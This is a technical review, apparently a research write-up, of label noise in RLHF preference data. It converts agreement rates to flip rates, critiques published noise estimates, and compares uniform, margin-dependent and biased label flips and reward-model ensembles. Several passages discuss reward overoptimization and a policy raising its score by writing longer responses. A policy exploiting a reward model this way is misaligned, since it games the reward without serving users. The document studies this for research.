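When errors are rare, disagreement is almost twice the flip rate, because a mistake by either annotator causes it.

Coste and colleagues treated the two as the same number. They cite agreement rates of 60% to 75% and mislabel 25% of their pairs to simulate the disagreement. But 75% agreement implies a flip rate of only 15%. (Their reading would be right if one of the two annotators never made a mistake, since every disagreement would then be the other's error.)

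*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites two published agreement rates. Labellers for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers about 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, the company's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

| Agreement rate | Where it comes from | Implied flip rate | Most information a label can keep |
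|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Top of the range that Coste and colleagues cite | 15% | 50% |
| 72.6% | InstructGPT labellers | 16% | 45% |
| 63% | Anthropic researchers and crowd workers | 25% | 26% |
| 62.5% | What a 25% flip rate would produce | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | Bottom of the range that Coste and colleagues cite | 28% | 20% |

The last column, (1 − 2ε)², is the upper limit on the fraction of information that survives random flips, and it equals 2A − 1. At 75% agreement, Coste and colleagues' 46,000 labels would be worth up to 23,000 clean ones, twice the limit at a 25% flip rate.

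*Aligning to Illusions* interprets the same 63% agreement as 10% to 15% noise, which seems too low. If crowd workers were wrong 15% of the time, the researchers would have to be wrong 31% of the time for agreement to fall to 63%.

In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues measured how often one annotator's choice differs from the majority vote of three. If everyone errs independently at rate ε, the majority is wrong with probability m = 3ε² − 2ε³, and the single annotator differs from it with probability ε + m − 2εm. The crowd workers differed 35% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 27%. Coste and colleagues' 25% flip rate is therefore close to right for these annotators, although their reasoning for it was wrong.

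AlpacaFarm's simulator looks too noisy by the same standard. Without flips, its simulated annotators disagreed with their majority 26% of the time, which implies an error rate of 20%. Flipping a quarter of their answers raises the error rate to 35%. At that rate, the formula predicts 43% disagreement, which is what Dubois and colleagues measured. A flip rate of about 12% would have matched the human annotators. Coste and colleagues flipped labels that had no errors to begin with, so their total error rate was 25%.

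These conversions assume that every pair is equally hard. If some pairs are harder than others, the same agreement rate implies more wrong labels, up to the disagreement rate. Suppose half of the pairs are coin tosses and annotators never err on the rest. Annotators will then agree 75% of the time, and a quarter of their labels will be wrong, which is the rate Coste and colleagues assumed. But all of those errors will be on pairs where neither response is noticeably better.

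The conversions also assume that annotators err independently. If two annotators both choose a longer but worse response, their agreement raises the estimated accuracy even though both are wrong. Agreement only measures how much individual labels scatter around the choice the group would make with many votes, so it can't reveal a bias that the whole group shares.

Finally, a dataset's labels can be more reliable than its individual annotators, because some developers collect several votes per pair and keep the majority. With three independent votes, an individual error rate of 25% leaves 16% of the labels wrong, and a rate of 15% leaves 6% wrong.

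### Noise estimates for public datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the noise in five public datasets ranged from 1% to 48%.

| Dataset | Annotators | Samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
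| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The estimate comes from Cleanlab, an open-source tool that compares each label with a classifier's prediction and flags labels that the classifier contradicts with enough confidence. The estimate is the share of samples that Cleanlab flags, so it depends on how easily a classifier can predict the labels as well as on how many are wrong.

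This probably explains most of the variation. The three low figures come from ratings of single responses: helpfulness from 0 to 4 in HelpSteer, overall quality from 1 to 10 in UltraFeedback, and severity of harm from 0 to 3 in PKU-SafeRLHF. Pan and colleagues split each scale into high and low. A classifier can often identify seriously harmful responses from the text alone, so its predictions will contradict few of those labels. HH-RLHF and SHP, which is a collection of preferences between Reddit comments, instead record which of two responses was preferred.

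The HH-RLHF training set contains 160,800 pairs, and the estimate covers exactly twice as many samples, so Pan and colleagues seem to have labelled each response separately as chosen or rejected. That would inflate the estimate even if every label were correct. Suppose the two responses in a pair come from the same distribution of quality and the better one always wins. A classifier given only one response and its exact quality can do no better than predict "chosen" whenever the response is above the median. Its predictions will match 75% of the labels and contradict the other 25%, even though every label is correct.

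The 39% figure is also hard to reconcile with the agreement data. If 39% of HH-RLHF labels were wrong, even an infallible judge would agree with only 61% of them, but Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers slightly more often than that. The 48% for SHP is close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so the classifier may simply have learned very little.

The low figures don't show that annotators are nearly perfect, either. A classifier trained on biased labels can learn the bias and then agree with the labels that follow it.

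### Checking labels with ten reward models

Wang and colleagues estimated the noise in HH-RLHF by training ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the difference over the ten models. This average, which they call the preference strength, was negative for about 25% of the training pairs. On those pairs, the models gave the rejected response a higher score on average, even though they had been trained on labels that favoured the chosen one.

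To test whether these labels were wrong, Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs by preference strength, split them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest groups, or 20% of the data, did worse than chance on validation pairs. Reversing the labels in those groups made them useful for training. Models trained on the next two groups were about 50% accurate, and those trained on the other six did clearly better than chance.

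They also had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs. Its labels matched the original ones on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest preference strength, 54.4% of pairs with a strength near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest.

This is good evidence that HH-RLHF contains many outright errors, perhaps at a rate not far below 25%. Uniform flips would produce a similar pattern, because sorting by preference strength would put the flipped pairs at the bottom. But the reward models and GPT-4 may share biases. If they all favour longer responses, a pair in which the annotator sensibly chose the shorter one can have a negative preference strength, and GPT-4 will agree with the reward models. Some of the 25% are probably correct labels that go against a shared bias.

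Reward models that differ only in training order can also be very similar. For one pair that Wang and colleagues consider mislabelled, the preference strength was −5.86, with a standard deviation of 0.75 across the ten models. With a spread that small, all ten must have preferred the rejected response. None of them had memorized the label, so averaging had no memorized error to remove.

### Errors on close pairs

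Unlike uniform flips, human errors should be more common when the two responses are close in quality. The Bradley-Terry model makes this assumption, predicting that annotators choose the worse response 45% of the time if the true rewards differ by 0.2 and 5% of the time if they differ by 3. This is a form of instance-dependent noise. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) rejects as unfounded the assumption that errors don't depend on the content, and lets the flip rate vary with response length, how predictable the text is and the difference in reward.

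Datasets with several annotators per pair support this. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; not the group that developed AdvPO) analysed MultiPref, in which four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could mark a preference as slight or significant. Annotators marked significant preferences for opposite responses in only 11% of pairs.

If each annotator reversed a clear preference 25% of the time, four annotators would split on 68% of the pairs that had a clear winner. For the split rate across all pairs to be 11%, no more than about one pair in six could have a clear winner. It seems more likely that clear winners are more common than that and annotators rarely reverse them.

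GPT-4's 54.4% agreement with the HH-RLHF labels on pairs of near-zero preference strength also fits, but less conclusively. Uniform flips at 25% would leave 75% of the labels on those pairs correct. Agreement close to 50% means the annotators, GPT-4, or both were nearly guessing.

People's choices also depend on how researchers ask for them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared direct rankings of two responses with preferences derived from separate ratings of each, and found that about 60% of the feedback could give contradictory results. The human annotators called the two responses equal in 31% of rankings and 41% of ratings, so many of the contradictions are probably between a preference and a tie, as would be expected when the responses are close in quality.

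The human experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* tested how firmly people hold their preferences. Fifty people, recruited on the online platform Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF. After ten of the comparisons, a new page showed participants the response they had selected and asked them to justify their choice. On four of those pages, the experimenter secretly substituted the rejected response, under a heading that said the participant had selected it.

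Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. In 21% of cases, they justified the swapped choice with details from the response they had rejected. In another 34.5%, their reasons fitted their original choice, but they did not object to the swap. The remaining justifications were too vague to trace to either response.

Psychologists call this choice blindness. The 91% figure suggests that many of these preferences are weak enough for people to give them up without noticing. But it isn't a rate of flipped labels, because participants had already made their choice when the swap happened, and ordinary annotation has no such step.

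The participants' original choices are more direct evidence about noise. They matched the HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, which would imply an error rate of about 33% if the participants and the original annotators were equally unreliable. The responses were 50 to 500 characters long and may be harder to tell apart than longer ones. *Aligning to Illusions* argues that weak preferences are the most susceptible to swaps, but its evidence comes from language model judges, and it reports no such comparison for people.

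For an ensemble, random errors on close pairs resemble a mild form of uniform flips. They have no common direction and so don't teach a false rule, and averaging can weaken the ones that only some members memorize. But mistakes on near-ties do less damage, so averaging has less to repair than it would after uniform flips at the same rate. (Experiments that deliberately reverse every close pair find much more damage, but that is far from the coin-toss errors of an uncertain annotator.)

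### Errors that follow visible features

Systematic noise biases labels in the same direction across many pairs. For example, an annotator who is short of time may favour the response that looks more thorough, and most other annotators may do the same.

The crowd workers in AlpacaFarm preferred the longer response 62% of the time and the one containing a list 69% of the time. These figures don't establish an error rate, because longer responses and lists are often better. Hosking and Blunsom (2023) found a clearer case of error in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had language models write responses that varied in assertiveness, and found that assertiveness skewed how many factual errors annotators perceived. Whether a statement is false doesn't depend on its tone, so at least some of those judgments must have been wrong.

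Reward models pick up such patterns readily. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied this with two datasets in which people ranked responses from their own conversations with chatbots. PRISM has about 58,000 preference pairs from 1,400 users, and Community Alignment has 137,000 from 770. For each dataset, they trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 different subsets of the users, so that each pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. They then calculated

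memorization = average probability of the human choice when the pair was in training − average probability when it was not.

A pair with a high value is one that the models get right only after seeing its label.

The models tended to prefer longer, more complex and more compliant responses on unseen pairs. They had to memorize many of the cases where people chose a brief answer or a refusal. In PRISM, where responses came from 21 language models, they also learned to recognize particular language models' styles and favour the language models that users generally preferred. Differences in these features, together with information about the users and conversations, explained 52% of the variation in performance on unseen pairs in PRISM and 38% in Community Alignment.

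Verhoeven and colleagues don't determine which human choices were mistakes. A user who picks a one-word answer may have wanted one. Their results are therefore evidence about what reward models learn from human labels, and only indirectly about how often the labels are wrong.

They are more informative about ensembles. The score for an unseen pair is already an average over about five reward models trained on different, though heavily overlapping, sets of users. The members of a typical ensemble all train on the same data, so they should differ even less. When the average still favours a long response over the short one that the user chose, adding more members of the same kind is unlikely to help.

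A shared bias also lowers the measured gain. In the best-of-n example, averaging five members with independent errors of variance 1 brought a gain of 29%. If all members also share a bias of variance 1, the gain falls to 17%, even though there is just as much independent error to remove. A test with uniform flips leaves out this bias, so it can overstate the percentage gain even when it gets the independent error right.

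### Errors that cluster by annotator

Annotators could also differ widely in their error rates and still average 25%. If half of them guessed at random and the other half never erred, a quarter of the labels would be wrong.

Dubois and colleagues found some variation of this kind when they recruited crowd workers for AlpacaFarm. They tested 34 candidates on 25 questions for which most of the researchers had agreed on the answer, and kept the 16 who matched those answers more than 70% of the time. With only 25 questions, some candidates must have passed or failed by luck. But one of the 16 later agreed with GPT-4 only about 50% of the time, far less than the others, and they removed that person's labels. If all 16 had labelled the same number of pairs, one annotator who guessed would have made about 3% of all the labels wrong.

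Other evidence suggests that unreliability is widespread rather than confined to a few people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the typical annotator in PRISM and another dataset routinely gave similar prompts and responses scores at least 15 points apart. In the choice-blindness experiment, 39 of the 50 participants missed all four swaps. If everyone had the same 9% chance of noticing each swap, about 34 would have missed all four, so the result is only weak evidence that some people were more attentive than others.

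Reliability may also vary within one person's work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences between annotators, such as background and beliefs, from changes in an annotator's state during the task. An annotator who tires would make errors that cluster in time.

How well an ensemble handles a group of annotators depends on whether its reward models can recognize that group. When an annotator guesses on randomly assigned pairs, the errors look like random flips to a reward model. But in Community Alignment, reward models were much worse at predicting the choices of users with at most a secondary education when those users were absent from the training data. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models were memorizing something about the group through its prompts and preferences.

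A low score on these users' pairs means that reward models can learn to treat one group's prompts differently, not that the users were wrong. Every member of an ensemble can learn to do this in the same way, since they all train on the same people's labels.

### Disagreement without error

Two annotators can choose different responses and both be right about what they prefer. One may want a quick answer, the other a full explanation. The gold reward model setup can't represent this difference because it gives each response a single score.

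Zhang and colleagues measured how common such disagreement is in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

They then examined samples of the diverging pairs by hand to find the causes. A pair could have more than one.

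| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers pairs in which a response contained a mistake, such as an invented fact, that annotators may have missed or judged differently. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences. This seems right for these datasets, but three of the researchers assigned the causes themselves, using 50 newly sampled pairs per dataset, and their agreement was only moderate. A careless annotator who picks the longer response would also look much like one who prefers long responses.

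*Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the related point that several responses to a prompt can be acceptable, in which case it's unclear what a single preferred response measures. If so, part of the 25% disagreement that Coste and colleagues simulated isn't noise in the usual sense, and more careful annotators wouldn't eliminate it.

Differences in taste can affect a reward model's training labels in the same way as random errors. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A, and the dataset records the choice of one person picked at random. The label will favour B 30% of the time, just as it would if everyone preferred A and 30% of labels were flipped. With one label per pair and no information about the annotator, a reward model cannot distinguish the two cases. Members of an ensemble may memorize different minority choices, and averaging their scores then moves the ensemble closer to the majority's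 preference.

Averaging can't represent the minority, though. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one response about as strongly on diverging pairs as on pairs with high agreement, even when trained on every annotator's vote. Models were also overconfident about ties. Skywork-Reward, a public reward model with 27 billion parameters, gave its preferred response an average probability of 84% when annotators agreed and 76% when most of them saw a tie. If every member of an ensemble learns to predict the majority's preference, the ensemble will appear confident, and a rule that penalizes disagreement among members won't detect that people are divided.

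Whether this counts as an error depends on the goal. If a developer wants to satisfy the average user, siding with the majority is correct, and uniform flips approximate the variation around the majority view reasonably well. If the developer wants responses to suit different users, the shared error is large, and neither an ensemble nor weight averaging addresses it.

### How good an approximation are uniform flips?

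Some human errors do look like random flips. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) reports that when annotators rechecked a human feedback dataset, they found plain mistakes alongside subjective cases and differences in criteria. They often left the notes blank for the mistakes, usually because these were obvious. The lowest-ranked pairs in Wang and colleagues' test also seem to include clear errors that the closeness of the responses can't explain.

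Uniform flips can also lose as much information as human noise does without reproducing its pattern of errors. If the flip rate ε varies from pair to pair, the average of (1 − 2ε)² is still 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate, as long as annotators err independently. A uniform flip rate chosen to match a measured agreement rate therefore matches this average too. For 75% agreement, that flip rate is about 15%.

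AlpacaFarm provides the best practical argument for the approximation. Dubois and colleagues ranked 11 systems using the simulator, with its random flips in the training labels, and again using human labels and human evaluation. The rank correlation was 0.98, or 0.94 among the methods they had trained themselves. The simulator evidently put training methods in roughly the right order even though its flips had the wrong pattern. But those methods included PPO and best-of-n with a single reward model, and none of them was designed to average out errors, so the simulator could rank them correctly and still exaggerate the benefit of an ensemble.

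Human preference noise may also include errors that aren't random. Dubois and colleagues saw overoptimization with human labels but not with a simulated flip rate of 17.5%. If they added those flips to the full pool of simulated annotators, the total error rate was about 30%, slightly more than the 27% implied by the human votes. Errors that people share would explain this, since they do harm without lowering agreement. However, the human and simulated experiments also differed in other ways.

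Uniform flips are therefore a reasonable substitute for inattention, guesses on close pairs and differences in taste, provided that the experimenter calculates the flip rate from the agreement rate instead of setting it equal to the disagreement rate. They are a poor substitute for biases that most annotators share, so a gain measured with uniform flips at a realistic rate is best read as a gain against the errors annotators don't share. Agreement data can't show how large the shared biases are.

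## Does the kind of injected noise change what a reward model learns?

The kind of noise probably does change what a reward model learns, but the most useful comparison is missing. Uniform random flips shrink a reward model's scores and make its rankings less accurate, but they don't seem to make it confidently wrong. If annotators favor some feature, such as length, their errors should teach the reward model to reward that feature. Experimenters have tested random flips far more than biased errors. They have also mostly measured accuracy, which can fall only slightly even when a reward model becomes much worse to optimize against.

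### Uniform flips

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept between 89% and 95% of their peak accuracy on held-out pairs. The other two, both using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, kept 85% and 79%. Shen and colleagues conclude that flips have little effect until they reach 30% to 40% of the labels.

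These percentages make the models seem to retain more than they do, because guessing is right half the time. If a reward model's peak accuracy is 70%, guessing achieves 71% of that peak. A model that keeps 95% of its peak accuracy is right 66.5% of the time and retains about four fifths of its advantage over guessing. One that keeps 79% is right about 55% of the time and retains about a quarter of that advantage.

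*Aligning to Illusions* reports a similar pattern for two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), trained for one pass over all 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 points at a flip rate of 10%, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%, where it was still above 61%. At 50% it was no better than guessing.

The small drop makes sense for a dataset this large. At a flip rate of 30%, each label keeps at most 16% of its information, so the 160,800 labels are equivalent to at most about 25,700 clean ones, which is like halving the dataset 2.6 times. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that each doubling of their dataset added about 1.1 points of accuracy, which would put the loss at roughly 3 points. With 20,000 pairs, the same flip rate would leave the equivalent of at most 3,200 clean labels, not far above Gao and colleagues' threshold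 of about 2,000 comparisons.

The score margin, the average difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, fell much faster than accuracy. *Aligning to Illusions* estimates that the margin halved at a flip rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma, and describes this as losing half of the reward signal.

That description seems too pessimistic, because even an ideal reward model would shrink its scores. If q is the probability that a label favours the chosen response after the flips, the score difference that best fits the labels is

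log[q/(1 − q)].

The reward margin between two responses halves at a flip rate of 19% if people prefer the chosen response 90% of the time, and at 25% if the pair is nearly tied. Neither pair's ranking changes. Gemma's margin halved at a higher flip rate than this calculation predicts, but its halving point comes from a curve fitted without data for flip rates between 30% and 50%.

Shen and colleagues observed the same shrinkage. As the flip rate rose, the probabilities that their reward models assigned to the chosen responses moved towards 50%. This made the models better calibrated, meaning their confidence was closer to their accuracy. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.18 to 0.09 when 30% of labels were flipped.

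Smaller scores don't affect best-of-n, because halving every score leaves the same response ranked first. In PPO with a KL penalty, halving every score has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the penalty coefficient. An experimenter who adds label flips and keeps the coefficient fixed therefore also tests a stronger penalty, unless the scores are rescaled.

Uniform flips also didn't make the models confident in a false rule, which is a good situation for an ensemble. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the share of test pairs the model ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% with clean labels to almost zero at a flip rate of 50%. The share it ranked incorrectly with high confidence did not rise.

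Reliance on length is a partial exception. The correlation between score and response length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 at flip rates of 10% and 20%, and to 0.29 at 30%. Length is probably easier to learn from noisy labels than the content of a response, so it makes up more of what the model still learns. Even at a correlation of 0.29, length accounts for only about 8% of the variance in scores.

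The paper's figure of 0.39 at a flip rate of 50% is a rank correlation, so it isn't comparable with the 0.16 for clean labels, which is a Pearson correlation. The Pearson correlation at 50% was 0.15. A reward model can't learn a preference for length from labels that are wrong half the time, so the rank correlation must have another source, perhaps the way the pre-trained network represents long text.

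### Why a small drop in accuracy can matter

A 4.5-point drop in accuracy is about a quarter of DeBERTa's advantage over guessing. If true rewards and errors are normally distributed, as in the best-of-n example, this drop corresponds to a 24% smaller gain from best-of-n. The gain is 18% smaller if a quarter of the test labels are wrong.

The net change in accuracy also leaves out changes that cancel. At a flip rate of 30%, DeBERTa ranked 20.4% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels. Accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, so about 12% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may come from the random seed alone, and an ensemble can average those out.

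A more serious problem is that accuracy weights every test pair equally, while optimization favors the responses that the reward model overrates most. Suppose the model badly overrates 1% of responses. Only about 2% of random pairs contain one, so these responses can lower accuracy by at most 2 points. But a sample of 64 responses contains at least one of them 47% of the time, and best-of-n will usually select it.

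*Aligning to Illusions* includes a small test of this kind, in which the noisy reward models chose among up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The clean reward model was the gold standard, and its score for the chosen response rose by 0.335 when the labels were clean and by almost nothing when half of them were flipped. Shen and colleagues measured only accuracy and confidence and didn't optimize a policy.

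The noisy models' own scores kept rising with n, which the paper compares to overoptimization, but the highest of n scores rises with n even if the scores are random. At a flip rate of 50%, the gold score stayed flat, so selection stopped helping but did no harm. The optimization was also light, at about 3.2 nats compared with 8.4 in Coste and colleagues' experiment. The gold model had learned from the same human labels as the noisy ones, so any bias they shared counted as quality. The test therefore confirms that flips reduce the benefit of best-of-n, but it provides little evidence about heavier optimization.

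### Flips aimed at easy or hard pairs

*Aligning to Illusions* also flipped 30% of the labels in two other versions, choosing the pairs with the largest margins, which it calls easy, in one and the pairs with the smallest, which it calls hard, in the other. Flipping the hard pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the easy pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model after the hard flips and 23% after the easy ones. The paper concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs do far more damage than errors on clear ones.

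A simple calculation suggests the opposite. Suppose a single feature determines quality, and the difference d in this feature between two responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At the start of training, each correct label pulls the reward model towards rewarding the feature, with strength proportional to d, and each flipped label pulls equally hard in the other direction. The table gives the net pull as a share of the pull when no labels are flipped.

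| Labels flipped | Remaining pull |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| The 30% of pairs with the smallest differences | 82% |
| A random 30% | 40% |
| The 30% of pairs with the largest differences | −2% |

Real reward models use many features, so this calculation could be misleading. But Wang and colleagues' results on the same dataset also point the other way, because reversing the labels on the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength made those pairs useful for training. If the margins in *Aligning to Illusions* are signed in the same way, the hard flips include roughly these pairs and should have helped. If the margins are absolute, the hard flips fall on pairs whose labels are close to random, so reversing them changes little.

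The paper doesn't explain how the margins were calculated, and HH-RLHF doesn't record how strongly annotators preferred a response. Accidentally swapping the two conditions would produce the reported pattern. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Even if it holds, it doesn't describe uncertain annotators. If the closest 30% of pairs were labeled at random, 15% of all labels would be wrong, and 91% of the pull in the example would remain.

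### Flips that depend on the size of the difference

A more realistic design makes flips likely when two options are close and rare when they are far apart. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of noise on an unusual type of label, which records whether response A is preferred over B more strongly than C is preferred over D. The paper's method, a variant of DPO, trains the policy to separate the responses more widely in the pair with the stronger preference.

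They kept the correct label with probability

σ((m_s − m_w)/τ),

where m_s and m_w are the margins of the stronger and weaker preferences, and the temperature τ controls the amount of noise. At τ = 1, a difference of 1 point between the margins gives a 27% chance of a flip, and a difference of 4 points gives a 2% chance.

Chittepu and colleagues raised τ from 1 to 16 and found that performance stayed stable or improved slightly. When they compared randomly chosen preferences, the policy's win rate against ordinary DPO rose from 56% to 59% and its accuracy on test pairs from 67.2% to 69.5%. They conclude that the method is robust to this noise and suggest that the flips may act as a regularizer.

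However, the comparison starts from labels that are already noisy. With clean labels, the same method had a win rate of 62.4% and an accuracy of 71.1%. If the other settings were the same, the noise at τ = 1 lowered the win rate by about 6 points, and further noise did not lower it any more.

At τ = 16, the noise is also no longer concentrated on close cases. UltraFeedback scores run from 1 to 10, so the margin between two responses is at most 9 points. If the margins are in these units, a pair with a 9-point margin still has a 36% chance of being flipped, and a pair with a 1-point margin has a 48% chance. These labels are close to coin tosses, yet the policy did slightly better than at τ = 1. In a separate test with uniform flips, win rates declined as the flip rate rose to 50%. The two results are hard to reconcile, unless the differences between runs are larger than they appear.

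In both tests, the noise affected only which preference counted as stronger. The preference for A over B stayed correct, so the policy never learned from a reversed pair. Chittepu and colleagues trained policies on the noisy labels using DPO, which has no separate reward model to overoptimize, so their results are weak evidence about how ordinary reward models respond to mistakes on close pairs.

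### Calibration errors and consistent biases

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, compared random errors with what they call systematic ones. They used HelpSteer2, where annotators rate how much better one response is than another on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model learns both scores and thresholds, such as how large a score difference must be before a slight preference becomes a clear one.

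The first test replaced some ratings with random ones. The second shifted some ratings by one level, to imitate annotators who misjudge the strength of a preference. Both tests measured accuracy and did not optimize a policy. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in per cent.

| Share of ratings changed | Random replacement | Moved by one level |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 80.4 | 82.8 |
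| 50% | 75.7 | 82.9 |
| 75% | 72.2 | 80.8 |
| 100% | 53.2 | 84.6 |

Replacing half of the ratings at random weakens their tendency to favour the better response about as much as flipping a quarter of ordinary labels. Performance fell by 8.6 points here, compared with 4.5 points for DeBERTa at a flip rate of 30%. The tests differ, but the small training set may also have contributed to the larger drop, since fewer than 9,000 pairs provide less redundancy to offset the noise.

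Moving every rating by one level made almost no difference. Accuracy was lower when 75% of the ratings were moved than when all of them were, so differences of 3 or 4 points are probably due to chance. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic biases.

But each rating that changed in this test was equally likely to move up or down, whatever the responses contained. A one-level move also can't reverse a preference, because a slight preference of +1 becomes either a tie or +2, and a clear preference of +2 stays positive. So the test shows that a reward model can tolerate imprecise ratings of preference strength when the ratings nearly always favor the right response.

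Some consistent errors would probably be harmless too. If annotators exaggerated every preference by one level, the model could compensate by moving its thresholds. A bias towards length is different because it depends on the responses. Suppose that annotators rate each pair as if the difference in quality were

r(y) − r(y′) + b[ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′)],

where r is the true reward, ℓ is the length of a response and b is the strength of the bias. No change in the thresholds can correct this, since the thresholds are the same for every pair. The model can fit the ratings perfectly, however, by learning the score r(y) + bℓ(y), which rewards length directly.

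More data would only make the model's estimate of b more precise. If the ratings of 100 pairs of equally good responses move up or down at random, about 50 pairs will favour the longer response and 50 the shorter one, so the errors will roughly cancel. If every annotator leans one level towards length, all 100 will favour the longer response. Averaging would preserve this bias, and a policy could raise its score just by writing more. Accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem if the test labels had the same bias, because predictions that reproduced it would count as correct.

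### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

When a program can check answers, developers can train a policy on the result without a reward model. Two 2026 papers tested the effect of noise in such rewards and reached opposing conclusions. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced the reference answers to mathematics problems with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy was 8 to 10 points lower than with correct answers when every reference answer was wrong, and 1.5 points lower when 10% were. Human errors in a set of database queries also lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) flipped the results of unit tests for programming problems. Performance was within 1 point of clean training at flip rates up to 20% and about 2 points lower at 30%,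 although given the uncertainty, the loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points.

The kind of noise explains part of the disagreement. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up and reversed the results for a whole group of answers together. On average, this kept the direction of the training signal and multiplied its size by 1 − 2p, where p is the flip rate, as uniform flips of preference labels do. Zhu and Kang's wrong answers stayed fixed throughout training and rewarded mistakes that the model already tended to make. When a small language model judged the code, Plesner and colleagues' best score was only 0.70, compared with 0.90 for clean rewards. A larger judge reached 0.87, but the two judges differed in accuracy as well as in the kind of errors they made. The amount of noise matters too, since Zhu and Kang's largest losses on mathematics come from data in which every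 answer is wrong. At 10% noise, the loss was 1.5 points in Zhu and Kang's experiment and 0.6 in Plesner and colleagues', a small gap for two different tasks and models.

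## Do the gains carry over to human labels?

Ensembles still beat single reward models when people supply the training labels. But the kind of ensemble that Coste and colleagues tested gains only a few points of win rate, and averaging doesn't remove errors that all the members make. Losses designed to resist wrong labels are harder to judge because their largest gains come from tests with added noise, sometimes of exactly the form the loss assumes.

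### Ensembles trained on human preferences

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of reward models on unaltered human preference labels for two tasks. They used Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons for summarizing Reddit posts, and about 22,000 of Anthropic's comparisons for answering as a helpful assistant. For a third task, summarizing news articles accurately, they trained the reward models on examples of whether one statement follows from another, not on preferences.

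Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether the members of an ensemble differ enough. They pre-trained T5 five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of training text. For each task, they fine-tuned every pre-trained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A fine-tuning ensemble combines five reward models from one pre-training run, as in Coste and colleagues' experiment, while a pre-training ensemble combines five from different runs.

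No people judged the responses. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same labels, scored them. PaLM-2-Large, a Google language model not trained on those labels, compared some of them as a check.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences, so each ensemble member's scores for a prompt can all shift by a different constant without changing the loss. These shifts don't affect how the mean score ranks responses, but they may change the ranking by lowest or median score. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty to the loss, η(r(x, y_c) + r(x, y_r))², which keeps the scores for each pair centred near zero.

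### What the pre-training seed changes

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. At 3 billion parameters, accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But their scores diverged on the responses that best-of-n selected. When one of these models chose the best of 64 summaries, the average score it assigned rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models from the same pre-training run scored the chosen summaries 2.63 on average, and models from other runs scored them 2.35.

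Changing the fine-tuning seed therefore revealed 0.25 points of overestimation, while changing the pre-training run revealed 0.53. Across the two preference tasks and three sizes, the fine-tuning figure is between 27% and 59% of the pre-training figure. So some of the error shared within a fine-tuning ensemble is specific to its pre-training run, and an ensemble drawn from several pre-training runs could average it out. WARM can't do this, because the models it averages must start from the same pre-trained network.

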